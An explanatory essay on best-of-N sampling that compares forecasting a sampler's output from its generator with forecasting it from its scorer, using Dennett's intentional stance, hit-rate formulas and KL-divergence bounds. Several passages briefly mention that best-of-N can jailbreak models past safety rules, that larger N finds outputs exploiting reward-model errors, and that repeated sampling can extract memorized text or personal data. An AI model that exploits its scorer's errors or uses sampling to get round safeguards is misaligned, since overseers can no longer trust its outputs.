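# When it is accurate to predict that a best-of-N sampler maximizes its scorer

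## Best-of-N sampling and two ways to forecast its output

Best-of-N sampling is a way to improve a generative model's output without retraining the model. The system generates N answers to one request, rates them all, and returns only the top-rated one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of how developers fit language models to human preferences, describes the method as reranking, in which a reward model, often used as a training signal, only sorts what the language model has already written. The method is simple and works with almost any model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists uses including producing training data for Meta's Llama 2 and getting models to break their own safety rules.

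A best-of-N sampler has two parts. The generator is the model that produces candidates, and its probability for an output is that output's chance of appearing in one draw. The scorer is the function that rates candidates. The procedure, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) sets it out, runs like this:

1. Draw N candidates from the generator, all from the same prompt and independently of one another.
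2. Apply the scorer to each candidate, which gives N numbers.
3. Return the candidate with the highest number.

Independence means that nothing about the third candidate, including its score, affects the fourth. The generator does not improve between draws, so all the improvement comes from the last step, choosing the highest-scoring candidate.

Suppose a news site needs a headline for an article on a rail strike. A language model writes five. Another model predicts what share of readers would click on each, and its predictions are 0.8%, 1.1%, 0.9%, 2.4% and 1.0%. The site publishes only the fourth headline. These numbers are invented, but their scale is about right. In the click records behind *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026), the median headline drew clicks from 1.0% of the readers who saw it, and a headline at the 95th percentile drew 3.1%. *LOLA* (2024)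 reports on models that select headlines this way, picking the one with the highest predicted click rate among those competing for the same article. Its data cover 17,618 tests and 77,245 headlines, so N was a little over four on average.

A scorer can be almost anything that assigns a number to a candidate, such as a reward model that imitates human preferences or a check on whether mathematics or code is correct. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also describes self-certainty, a score computed from the generator's own output probabilities without an outside judge.

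Some scorers are based on real-world outcomes. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward model trained on real click rates. The researchers used pairs of ads that differed only in body text, each shown at least 2,000 times, so that they could attribute differences in clicks to the wording. They used the reward model to train a generator, but it could also rank N finished candidates. A site can also skip prediction, show all N headlines to real readers and keep the one with the highest measured click rate. The score is then a measured outcome, but it is noisy. A headline with a true click rate of 1% gets 20 clicks on average from 2,000 showings, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so a headline with a true rate of 1.2% (24 clicks on average) will often lose to it. The sampler returns the headline with the highest measured click rate,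 which may not be the one with the highest true rate.

The same caution applies to every scorer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that a larger N can make it easier to find outputs that exploit a reward model's errors. Those outputs may be poor answers, but they don't undermine a forecast that the sampler will return what the scorer rates highly, because that forecast is only about scores. If the click model overrates headlines in capital letters, a forecaster should predict headlines in capital letters.

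### Predicting from a goal and predicting from the mechanism

Someone trying to predict what sort of headline the site will publish could study what the language model usually writes or what the click model rates highly.

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes a similar choice for a person playing chess against a computer. The player can predict the machine's next move by working through its program, which Dennett calls the design stance. The player could in principle trace the electrical states of the hardware instead (the physical stance), but this would be far too much work. The player can also take the intentional stance, which means working out the best move, given the rules and the aim of checkmate, and predicting that the computer will make it. Dennett wrote that the best chess computers had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, so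 a human opponent's best hope was to assume the computer would make a good move and prepare for it.

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), reprinted in his book *The Intentional Stance*, turns this into a procedure. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Whether a chess computer *really* wants to win makes no difference to the prediction. Dennett says that anyone is free to adopt this stance or not, but that how well it predicts, once adopted, is an objective fact. A dispute over whether to treat a system as pursuing a goal can therefore become a dispute over how often the resulting predictions are correct. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues have since built a formal measure of goal-directedness on this idea (*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, 2024).

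A best-of-N sampler aims for a high score and picks the highest-scoring of its N candidates. Someone who could see the candidates and their scores would predict the output every time, but a forecaster normally has to predict before the candidates are drawn. Under Dennett's recipe, the forecaster must consider what the system has to work with as well as what it aims at, and the sampler has only the N candidates from the generator. It cannot output a headline that the generator did not write this time, however highly the click model would have rated it.

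The mechanism is also simpler here than in chess. Beirami and colleagues give a formula for the exact probability of each result, based on the generator's probability for every output and the order in which the scorer ranks them. The calculation is easy for a coin flip, but nobody can list all the headlines a language model might write, let alone rank them, so a forecaster relies on whichever they know better, the generator or the scorer.

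### A description can be useful without being exact

In *True Believers*, Dennett says that the intentional stance works "not perfectly". It can make coarse predictions where it cannot make exact ones. It can predict with some confidence which side a politician will take in a labour dispute, but not the exact words of the politician's speech. It cannot predict exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, though it may well rule out one kind of purchase today. In chess it often fails to single out one move, but it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

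*Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) makes the point precise with a picture. A program prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to form five black bars, and then flips some of the dots at random. Listing all 900 dots takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, "black bars, with the following exceptions" takes far fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real whenever some description of the data is shorter than the full list. As the noise grows, so does the list of exceptions, until describing the bars and their exceptions takes as many bits as listing every dot.

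Dennett then imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses the simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he works much harder over each bet but is wrong only 5% of the time. Both can get rich if they allow for their own error rates when choosing odds. Jones may come out ahead, because his simple rule takes less work and lets him place more bets. Dennett grants that a forecast from the physical details would beat one from either the design stance or the intentional stance, but it would take too much computation.

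For a sampler, this means that "it will return whatever the scorer rates highest" may be a good forecast even if it is sometimes false, provided that it comes with an error rate and improves on what the forecaster could have said without it. Dennett illustrates the danger with the lectern in his lecture room. One could call the lectern a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The resulting prediction, that it will stay put, is always correct but worthless, because everybody already knew the lectern would not move and Dennett had picked the belief and the desire to fit.

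### Two rival forecasts

The generator forecast is that the output will look like one ordinary draw from the generator. The scorer forecast is that the output will be whatever the scorer rates highest within a stated set of outputs. If the language model mostly writes flat factual headlines and the click model rates questions highest, the generator forecast is a flat factual headline and the scorer forecast is a question. When the generator's usual output is also the one the scorer rates highest, the two forecasts agree, so their success is not evidence for one over the other.

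The generator forecast leaves out the selection step, and the scorer forecast leaves out the fact that the sampler can choose from only N candidates. Which omission causes the larger error depends on N.

Beirami and colleagues give the smallest case that shows this. The generator has only two possible outputs, headlines A and B, each with probability 1/2, and the scorer rates B above A. The sampler returns A only if all N candidates are A, which has probability 1/2^N, so it returns B with probability 1 − 1/2^N.

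At N = 1 that probability is 0.5, the same as for the generator alone. Every best-of-N sampler matches its generator at N = 1, because it returns its only candidate however low the score. Reversing the scorer, so that it rates A above B, would change nothing at N = 1 but would cut B's chance from 0.75 to 0.25 at N = 2. Describing the one-candidate sampler as "trying to get clicks" is as uninformative as the similar description of the lectern, and it also predicts the wrong output half the time.

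One way to compare the two forecasts is by hit rate, the share of cases in which a forecast is correct. The generator forecast treats A and B as equally likely, so a forecaster who relies on it can only guess and is right half the time at every N. The scorer forecast is always B, which is correct with probability 1 − 1/2^N. The two hit rates are equal at N = 1, and the scorer forecast has the higher hit rate at every larger N.

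The hit rate does not punish overconfidence. The log score does: it is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened, and higher is better. The generator forecast gives 0.5 to each headline and so scores −0.69 whatever happens. A scorer forecast that says "B, certainly" does splendidly until the first A, when its score is minus infinity. On average, then, it loses to the generator forecast at every N, even at N = 10, where A turns up about once in a thousand runs. The remedy is Jones's. The forecaster sets aside some probability for error, and the amount matters, as a short calculation shows:

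| N | Chance that the sampler returns B | Average log score, 10% set aside for A | Average log score, 5% set aside for A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.20 | −1.52 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.65 | −0.79 |
| 3 | 0.875 | −0.38 | −0.42 |
| 5 | 0.97 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| 10 | 0.999 | −0.11 | −0.05 |

The scorer forecast passes the generator forecast's −0.69 at two candidates with 10% set aside, and at three with 5% set aside. Both columns use the same sampler and differ only in the forecaster's confidence.

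The crossover is the smallest N at which the scorer forecast beats the generator forecast under a stated measure of accuracy. It comes almost immediately in this example, which favors the scorer forecast in two ways. First, half of all draws are already the top-rated output, B, which is unusual for headlines. If the generator wrote B only once in a thousand draws, five candidates would include it about 0.5% of the time, and the forecast "the sampler will return B" would almost always be wrong. Second, with only two possible outputs, predicting the kind of output is the same as predicting the exact output. A real headline writer has a great many possible outputs, so the two predictions differ greatly. With five candidates, the chance that the published headline falls in the top tenth of the generator's output by predicted clicks is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, compared with 10% for a single draw.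 So at the same N, the claim that a sampler "maximizes its scorer" can be useless as a forecast of the exact words but quite informative about the kind of headline.

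## Stating the forecast: highest among which outputs?

Nobody can mark the forecast "it will return whatever the scorer rates highest" right or wrong until it says highest among which outputs. There are four natural ways to finish the sentence. The sampler will return:

- the highest-scoring of the N candidates it draws;
- the highest-scoring output that the generator can produce;
- the highest-scoring output of all, whether or not the generator can produce it;
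- an output from the top 1% (or some other fraction) of the generator's draws, ranked by score.

For one sampler at one N, these claims can run from certainly true to certainly false.

### The highest of the N candidates

This version is true by construction for every generator, every scorer and every N. Like the prediction that Dennett's lectern will stay put, it is always correct but gives an editor no information about what tomorrow's headline will look like.

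The claim is useful after the draw, when an engineer with a log of the candidates and their scores can check that the sampler returned the highest-scoring one. A mismatch means the software has a bug.

### The highest of everything the generator can produce

Suppose that one output scores higher than anything else the generator can write for a given prompt. Call the generator's probability for that output e (a probability here, not the base of natural logarithms). If the output is among the N candidates, the sampler returns it, because nothing can beat it and, barring ties, nothing can equal it. The hit rate is therefore the chance that it turns up at least once in N draws:

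1. One draw misses it with probability 1 − e.
2. The draws are independent, so all N miss it with probability (1 − e)^N.
3. At least one draw finds it with probability 1 − (1 − e)^N.

The hit rate after N draws is 1 − (1 − e)^N, so reaching a chosen hit rate h takes N = ln(1 − h)/ln(1 − e) draws, rounded up. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so N is roughly −ln(1 − h)/e. That works out to about 0.69/e draws for a 50% hit rate and about 3/e draws for 95%.

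For a question with a short answer, where the highest-scoring wording has e = 0.05, the exact formula gives 14 draws for an even chance of drawing that wording and 59 for a 95% chance. The rules of thumb give 13.9 and 60. The wording first appears after 20 draws on average, but a sampler with N = 20 misses it 36% of the time.

The same formula appears in research on how often language models reproduce passages from their training data. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, used it to calculate how many attempts someone would need to extract a particular passage from a model word for word. They checked it on 250 Wikipedia passages by having the model Pythia 6.9B write 1,000 continuations, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated ones. They also show that a forecaster can get the probability of a known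 text without sampling. Running the text through the model once gives the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text.

Knowing which text to feed in is harder. Beirami and colleagues point out that someone running a best-of-N sampler observes only the generator's probability for the winning output, not e. In one of their invented examples, the generator has 200 possible outputs, and the three that score highest have probabilities of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, in that order. Their formula for the sampler's output implies that at N = 10,000 the second-best output wins about 90% of the time and the best less than 10%, so anyone watching the sampler would mistake the second-best output for the best.

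Length matters even more, because the probability of a text is a product over its tokens and so shrinks exponentially as the text grows. Suppose a fairly predictable reply has 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 22%. Its log-probability is about −150, so its probability is about 7 × 10^−66, and an even chance of drawing it takes about 10^65 draws. A machine drawing a trillion replies a second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10^29. For a long reply, then, "the sampler will return the best thing the generator can write" is false in practice at every N anyone could run, even though its hit rate approaches 1 in theory as N grows.

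Whether this version of the forecast is usable therefore depends heavily on the prompt. Beirami and colleagues tried four prompts on Google's language model Gemma 2, first with a scorer that rated replies by their probability under the model, then with one that preferred short replies. The top-rated reply had a large probability for some prompts, including "What is the capital of France?" A reply to a request for three tips on staying healthy can be worded in far more ways.

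A forecaster should not average e over many prompts and put the average into the formula, because when e varies, this overstates the hit rate at any N above 1. Suppose e is 0.1 for half the prompts and 0.0001 for the other half. The average is about 0.05, which would give a 95% hit rate at N = 59. The actual rate is about 50%, because the sampler nearly always finds the top output for the first half and almost never for the second.

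Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in models that made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula requires. The success rate averaged over all the problems improved much more slowly, because a few problems had tiny chances of success.

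### The highest of all possible outputs

The click model could score any string, including headlines the language model would never write. If one of those has the highest score of all, the forecast that the sampler will return it is wrong at every N, because e is zero in the formula and so 1 − (1 − 0)^N is also zero.

This can easily happen because many systems use top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step and sets the probability of all the others to zero. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses k = 40 with models such as Llama 1, whose vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. That excludes 31,960 tokens at every step, and the sampler cannot produce a headline that needs an excluded token at any step.

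Without a cutoff of this kind, a language model gives every token a nonzero probability. It can therefore generate any text within the length limit, so the highest-scoring text within that limit is also the highest-scoring text the model can generate. This rarely makes the forecast accurate in practice. If the highest-scoring output is a strange string that exploits an error in the click model, its probability may be so small that the sampler would need something like 10^200 draws to produce it, which is practically the same as never producing it.

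### The top fraction of the generator's draws

A forecaster who doesn't need the exact words can, for example, accept near-copies. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Llama 1 13B continues a passage from *The Great Gatsby* word for word with probability 0.143. Including two other continuations that differ only slightly from the original raises the probability to 0.358. By the formula above, a 95% chance of seeing at least one such continuation then requires 7 draws instead of 20.

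But the sampler returns a near-copy only if one is among the candidates and scores highest. A small change of wording can lower a headline's score so much that the sampler selects a quite different headline instead. The formula applies to a group of outputs only if every member of the group scores higher than every output outside it.

The top fraction always meets that condition. It is the highest-scoring fraction q of a huge number of the generator's draws, such as the top 1%. If any of the N candidates falls in the top fraction, the winner must too, since nothing outside can outscore it. The sampler misses only when all N candidates fall outside, which has probability (1 − q)^N, so the hit rate is 1 − (1 − q)^N. The rules of thumb become 0.69/q draws for an even chance and 3/q for 95%. For the top 1%, the exact numbers are 69 and 299.

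This is the earlier formula with q in place of e, and for good reason. When the top output by itself accounts for 5% of all draws, the top 5% consists of that one output, and the two forecasts are the same. They come apart when each individual output is rare:

| What the forecast names | Chance per draw | Draws for a 50% hit rate | Draws for a 95% hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any output in the top 10% | 0.1 | 7 | 29 |
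| The single best short answer | 0.05 | 14 | 59 |
| Any output in the top 1% | 0.01 | 69 | 299 |
| Any output in the top 0.1% | 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 |
| The single best long reply | 7 × 10^−66 | about 10^65 | about 4 × 10^65 |

Engineers have relied on this kind of target for decades. In *Universal Alignment Probabilities and Subset Selection for Ordinal Optimization*, Lau and Ho (1997) considered systems such as factories and communication networks, which have too many possible designs to test them all. They proposed looking for a design in the top few percent instead of the single best one, which they called goal softening. Moving the target from the top 0.005% to the top 5% cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of about 1,000. With 1,000 samples, the chance of missing the top 5% is about 5 in 10^23.

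In *BOOST*, Chehade and Karaki (2025) used the same formula to choose the size of the battery and solar panels for a small local power grid. They sampled 90 designs, enough for a 99% chance of including one from the top 5%. Their test had only 100 designs in all, so the top 1% was the single best design, and the sample had a good chance of including it, which it did.

Lau and Ho also warn that the top 1% of ten billion designs still contains a hundred million of them, and that the worst of these may perform much worse than the best. A high rank therefore doesn't guarantee a score close to the maximum. For a sampler, the ranking also covers only what the generator writes, so if the language model writes only dull headlines, the top 1% will be the least dull of them.

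The hit rate 1 − (1 − q)^N depends only on q and N, so it is the same whatever the headlines, clicks or model. A run of successes at the predicted rate is therefore evidence only that the sampler works as designed. The forecast becomes informative about the output once the forecaster knows what the top 1% look like, for example from reading the ten highest-scoring headlines out of a thousand.

### Why one sampler can earn opposite verdicts

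A sampler that writes long replies with N = 299 returns a reply from the top 1% of the generator's draws 95% of the time. It returns the generator's single best possible reply about twice in 10^63 runs, according to the probability worked out above. Two people may agree completely on how this sampler behaves but disagree about whether it maximizes its scorer, because they have different sets of outputs in mind.

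Raising N tenfold, from 299 to 2,990, lets the forecaster predict a reply in the top 0.1% with almost the same confidence as a reply in the top 1% at the smaller N. The single best reply also becomes ten times more likely, but its probability is still far too small to justify predicting it.

With short answers, the disagreement mostly disappears. At e = 0.05 and N = 299, the sampler misses the single best answer about twice in ten million runs, so both people can say it maximizes its scorer.

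### Choosing the set from the decision

The right set depends on what the forecaster will do with the forecast. If the decision depends on one particular text, such as the one correct answer to a sum or a credit card number the sampler might leak, the forecast has to name that text and use its probability. Hayes and colleagues decline to say what number of attempts or what probability should count as worrying, because a risk that is tolerable for a stock phrase may be unacceptable for personal data.

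An editor deciding how many headlines to generate usually doesn't care about the exact words, so the top fraction is the better choice, and the editor should pick the largest q that would still be satisfactory. If any headline in the top 10% will do, 29 candidates are enough for 95% confidence, while the top 1% requires about ten times as many. When the budget fixes N instead, the 3/q rule can be reversed to give the fraction one can promise with 95% confidence, which is about 3/N. At N = 100 that is the top 3%. For small N this approximation is too rough, and the exact fraction is 1 − 0.05^(1/N). With five candidates, one can promise only a headline in the top 45%, and usually none of the five will be exceptional.

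The highest score among all possible outputs is mainly useful as a ceiling. If the scorer would give no possible headline a predicted click rate above 6%, no sampler will return one rated higher, and the editor can rule out a plan that needs 8%.

The forecaster should write down the chosen set before the draw, including the value of q if there is one. Someone who waits for the result can nearly always find a fraction that makes the sampler look like a maximizer, or one that makes it look like a failure.

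A forecaster should also state which ranking the forecast uses. When the score is a measured click rate, the formula gives the chance that the winner is in the top 1% by *measured* click rate, which is partly luck. The chance that it is in the top 1% by true click rate is lower. *Ordinal Optimisation for the Gaussian Copula Model* (2019) covers the case where a searcher ranks candidates by an observed value and wants to know how likely the selection is to include one from the best fraction by a value not yet observed. That probability depends on how strongly the two values are related, as well as on N and q.

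## How far N candidates can move the output away from the generator

The formula that Beirami and colleagues give for the probability of each result shows how strongly the generator still shapes the output at a given N. Take an output that the generator writes with probability p. Let F be its percentile, which is the chance that one generator draw scores no higher than this output does, and suppose that no two outputs have the same score. Then:

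1. All N candidates score no higher than this output with probability F^N.
2. All N candidates score strictly lower than it with probability (F − p)^N.
3. The sampler returns this output when no candidate beats it and at least one candidate equals it, so the probability is F^N − (F − p)^N.

In one of their examples, the generator has three outputs, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from the lowest-scoring to the highest-scoring. The formula gives:

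| N | Lowest-scoring output | Middle output | Highest-scoring output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 10 | under 0.0001 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 20 | under 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The middle output becomes more likely at first, because a second candidate often replaces the worst output with the middle one. The generator produces the middle output so often that it remains the most likely result up to N = 6, even though the scorer rates the top output higher. At N = 7, the top output becomes more likely.

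### No output becomes more than N times as likely

The formula is simpler when each output is improbable, because an output then almost never appears more than once among the candidates. It can occupy any of the N places, and the other N − 1 candidates must all score lower, so the sampler returns it with probability of about p × N × F^(N−1). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses this form and argues that it is a very close approximation for language models, which have a vast number of possible responses, each with a low probability.

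Selection therefore multiplies the generator's probability by N × F^(N−1):

| N | Median output | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Very best output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 3.9 | 9.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 100 | about 10^−28 | 0.003 | 37 | 91 | 100 |
| 1,000 | about 10^−298 | about 10^−43 | 0.04 | 368 | 1,000 |

The multiplier never exceeds N, and this cap doesn't depend on the approximation. The sampler can return an output only if that output is among the N candidates, and the chance of that is at most N × p. The same argument works for any group of outputs and any scorer. If the generator puts a pun in one headline out of a thousand, a sampler with N = 5 publishes a pun at most 0.5% of the time, even if the click model scores puns above everything else.

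There is no such limit on how much less likely selection can make an output. A headline with the median score becomes about 50 times less likely at N = 10 and practically disappears at N = 100. Selection makes an output more likely only if it scores above roughly the 77th percentile at N = 10, the 95th at N = 100 and the 99.3rd at N = 1,000. Someone who knows the scorer can therefore rule out many outputs, but can predict much less about which of the remaining ones will appear.

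Among those remaining outputs, the generator's probabilities still affect which one is published. At N = 5, selection favors a headline at the 99th percentile over one at the 90th by a factor of (0.99/0.90)^4, or about 1.46. If the generator is twice as likely to write the worse headline, the site is still more likely to publish that one. At N = 100 the factor is about 12,500, but the probabilities of individual texts can differ by more than that. A single word in the better headline to which the generator gives a probability of 1 in 20,000 is enough to cancel the advantage.

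### What knowing the scorer is worth

KL divergence puts a single number on the distance between the sampler and its generator. It is the average log score lost by forecasting with one distribution when another is true. Here, it is what the generator forecast loses compared with a forecaster who knows the sampler's exact output distribution. For individually improbable outputs, the calculation is short:

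1. An output at percentile F is N × F^(N−1) times as likely from the sampler as from the generator, so the better-informed forecaster gains log N + (N − 1) log F when it appears.
2. The winner's percentile behaves like the highest of N random numbers between 0 and 1, and the average logarithm of that highest number is −1/N.
3. The average gain is therefore log N − (N − 1)/N.

That comes to 0.19 nats at N = 2, 1.40 at N = 10, 3.62 at N = 100 and 5.91 at N = 1,000. No forecast has a better average log score than the true distribution, so knowing the scorer can improve the generator forecast's average log score by at most these amounts.

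The shift that N candidates can produce is small compared with the entropy of a long reply. If a generator's 100-token replies have an entropy of 150 nats, the generator forecast has an average log score of −150 on an ordinary draw. If winning replies are about as hard to predict as ordinary ones, a forecaster who knows the scorer perfectly still scores about −144 on average at N = 1,000. Nearly all of the uncertainty about the wording comes from the generator, and choosing among a thousand candidates hardly reduces it.

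A few nats can still be enough to predict a coarser feature of the output. At N = 299, the formula allows a gain of 4.70 nats. Suppose the forecaster has to predict only whether the output will come from the top 1% of the generator's draws. The generator forecast gives this a probability of 1%, and the true probability is 95%. Forecasting 95% instead of 1% gains 4.18 nats on average, which is almost everything the scorer can contribute, so the rest of the wording is nearly as unpredictable as before.

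### When the formula is too high

Researchers had long used log N − (N − 1)/N as the exact KL divergence of a best-of-N sampler from its generator, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. The derivation above assumes that no output appears twice among the candidates. When outputs repeat, the extra copies give the sampler no new options, so it moves less far from its generator than the formula implies.

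The error is provably at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability that two generator draws are identical. That probability can't exceed the probability of the generator's most likely output, so the formula is nearly exact when N² times the most likely output's probability is small. If no output has a probability above one in a billion, the error at N = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats.

The opposite case is a top output so common that the sampler draws it many times over. Call its probability e, as before. Once N × e is large, the sampler returns the top output almost every time, and the KL divergence stops growing at −log e, while the formula keeps rising with log N. The error has no upper limit. The table compares long replies, for which the formula holds, with the short-answer case (e = 0.05 and every other output individually improbable) and the two equally likely headlines:

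| N | Long replies (the formula) | Short answer, e = 0.05 | Two equally likely headlines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.96 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.00 | 0.69 |

The short-answer column also shows that the N² condition is stricter than necessary. At N = 10, N² times the largest probability is 5, which is not small, but the formula is still correct to two decimal places.

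The KL divergence can also level off and then grow again as N increases. Beirami and colleagues consider a generator with five outputs, where the best has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. With a few dozen candidates, the sampler nearly always returns the best of the four common outputs, and the KL divergence settles near 1.39 nats. It stays close to that value until N reaches the thousands, when the rare best output begins to appear and the divergence climbs towards 9.21 nats. Someone who measured it only at N = 50 and N = 100 could easily conclude that more candidates would not increase it.

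Since e is usually unknown, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that uses the generator's probability for the winning output. They conjecture, but have not proved, that on average this estimate is never below the true KL divergence, and tens of thousands of random numerical trials support this. On their capital-of-France prompt, the estimate was close to a tighter bound they could calculate, while the old formula was already much too high at N of about 20. A forecaster can therefore treat the formula as an upper bound and expect the true divergence to be well below it whenever the generator keeps giving the same answer.

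### The score that the sampler maximizes

The sampler's distribution is also the solution to a maximization problem. Imagine choosing any distribution Q over outputs, with the aim of making this quantity as large as possible:

(N − 1) × (average of log F under Q) − (KL divergence of Q from the generator)

The average of log F rewards outputs with high percentiles, and the KL divergence penalizes Q for moving away from the generator. If P is the approximate best-of-N distribution, p × N × F^(N−1), then the whole quantity equals −log N minus the KL divergence of Q from P. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so P is the only distribution that maximizes the quantity.

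*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) derived this expression as a lower bound on an exact objective for best-of-N. *BOND* (2024) gives an exact version for outputs of any probability by adding a correction to log F. When every output is improbable, the correction is practically the same for all of them, so it does not affect the choice.

The description also works as a training target. Amini and colleagues took a GPT-2 model that writes film reviews and trained it to imitate best-of-N sampling with a single draw. The scorer was a classifier of positive sentiment. Of the training methods they compared, theirs came closest to real best-of-N sampling. Models trained on the simpler expression above performed about as well as those trained on the exact objective.

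N sets the balance between an output's score percentile and the penalty for moving away from the generator. At N = 1, the percentile has no weight, so the best choice is the generator itself. As N grows, the penalty matters less, and in the limit only the top-rated output remains.

The first term uses the logarithm of the percentile rather than the score. If the click model doubled or squared all its predictions, the ranking would stay the same, and so would the sampler's behavior. In contrast, a system that maximized the average raw score minus a KL penalty would multiply the generator's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score and is not capped at N.

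Suppose the click model mistakenly predicts a 90% click rate for some odd string, when a headline at the 99th percentile gets 4%, and suppose each percentage point is worth one nat. Compared with the generator, maximizing the raw score would multiply the ratio of the odd string's probability to the headline's by about 2 × 10^37. Best-of-100 would multiply it by 2.7, because it uses only the scores' percentiles, and the odd string is at most one percentile above the headline.

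*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, best-of-N comes close to the raw-score maximizer as outputs get longer, provided that N grows exponentially with their length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) makes the same comparison for text in which each token depends on earlier ones. These results concern the limit of long outputs, where the required N becomes very large. Even if N grows at only 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token reply takes about 22,000 candidates and a 200-token reply takes about 500 million.

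Gui and colleagues get a result for ordinary values of N by using the win rate, the chance that an output outscores a fresh draw from the generator. For best-of-N, the win rate is N/(N + 1) when repeats are negligible. This is less than one percentage point below the highest win rate that any distribution could achieve at the same KL divergence when N = 2, and the gap is even smaller at larger N. So best-of-N is almost optimal if the aim is to beat the generator's typical output while staying close to the generator. There can be more room to improve the raw scores, because the win rate doesn't measure how large each win is.

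### Is the sampler maximizing or only sampling?

Contributors to an online AI alignment forum have argued over whether sampling with the help of a scorer amounts to maximizing the score. One side says that they are different procedures with very different results. If a language model writes five 600-token essays in praise of a company and we keep the one a sentiment classifier scores highest, the result will probably be a sensible essay. Searching all possible texts for the highest sentiment score may instead produce the word "good" repeated 600 times.

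Others argue that best-of-N sampling maximizes the score minus a penalty for departing from the generator. If so, samplers may share the problems of other maximizers, such as a tendency to find inputs that the scorer rates too highly.

The algebra above supports the second side on the narrow point. When each individual output is improbable, best-of-N and the penalized maximizer are the same distribution, so no experiment on the outputs could tell them apart. The description also isn't empty like that of Dennett's lectern, because the scorer's ranking and the value of N fix the goal in advance.

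The penalized maximizer chooses a probability distribution over outputs, and one output is then drawn from it at random. Penalizing each text for its own improbability and returning the single text with the best total would remove the random draw, but this is a different problem with a different answer. The KL penalty includes a term that favors spreading probability over many outputs, and this term disappears when a single text must be chosen.

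Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but almost every real sequence has around 60. Each of those sequences is less likely than 100 heads, but there are vastly more of them. Ordinary essays likewise outnumber repetitive ones, so a sampler can return sensible essays even when the text with the best total is repetitive nonsense.

*A∗ Sampling* describes the Gumbel-max trick, which draws an exact sample from a distribution by adding independent Gumbel noise to the log-probability of each option and returning the option with the highest total. One could therefore describe best-of-N as maximizing (N − 1) log F + log p + noise over single outputs. This doesn't help a forecaster much, because with e^150 equally likely outputs, the largest noise term would be around 150, and the noise would largely decide which output won.

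At any N, the penalty for moving away from the generator keeps each string within N times its original probability, so "maximizer" is misleading if it leads people to expect the strangest string that fools the scorer. "Just sampling" is also misleading if it suggests ordinary output, since at N = 100 the sampler almost never returns anything below the 90th percentile of scores. Describing the sampler as maximizing log percentile, with a penalty for moving away from the generator, is accurate and makes both mistakes less likely. "A maximizer of its scorer" omits the penalty, which largely determines the output when N is small.

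### Soft best-of-N

In plain best-of-N, the only setting is N, and raising it both provides more candidates and weakens the penalty for moving away from the generator. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a sampler that controls these two effects separately. It draws and scores N candidates, then picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(score/λ), where λ is a temperature. As λ approaches zero, the sampler becomes ordinary best-of-N. When λ is very large, it picks evenly among the candidates, which is the same as drawing once from the generator.

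With λ fixed, adding candidates brings the soft sampler closer to the distribution that maximizes the average raw score minus λ times the KL divergence from the generator. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the sampler and that distribution is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/N, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. With N = 1,000, this bound is about 0.04 nats at λ = 0.2 but 5.5 nats at λ = 0.1, where it guarantees very little. It gives no guarantee for plain best-of-N, where λ is zero. In the paper's example with three outputs, the average score of plain best-of-N is clearly lower than that of the raw-score maximizer at the same KL divergence from the generator, until N reaches about 50.

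The soft version also has a tighter cap. With scores between 0 and 1, no output becomes more than N/(1 + (N − 1)e^(−1/λ)) times as likely as under the generator. At λ = 0.2, this cap is 9.4 for N = 10 and 129 for N = 1,000, and it never exceeds about 148 for any N. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) prove in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* that the logarithm of the same expression limits the KL divergence from the generator, so at λ = 0.2 knowing the scorer can improve predictions of the output by at most 5 nats.

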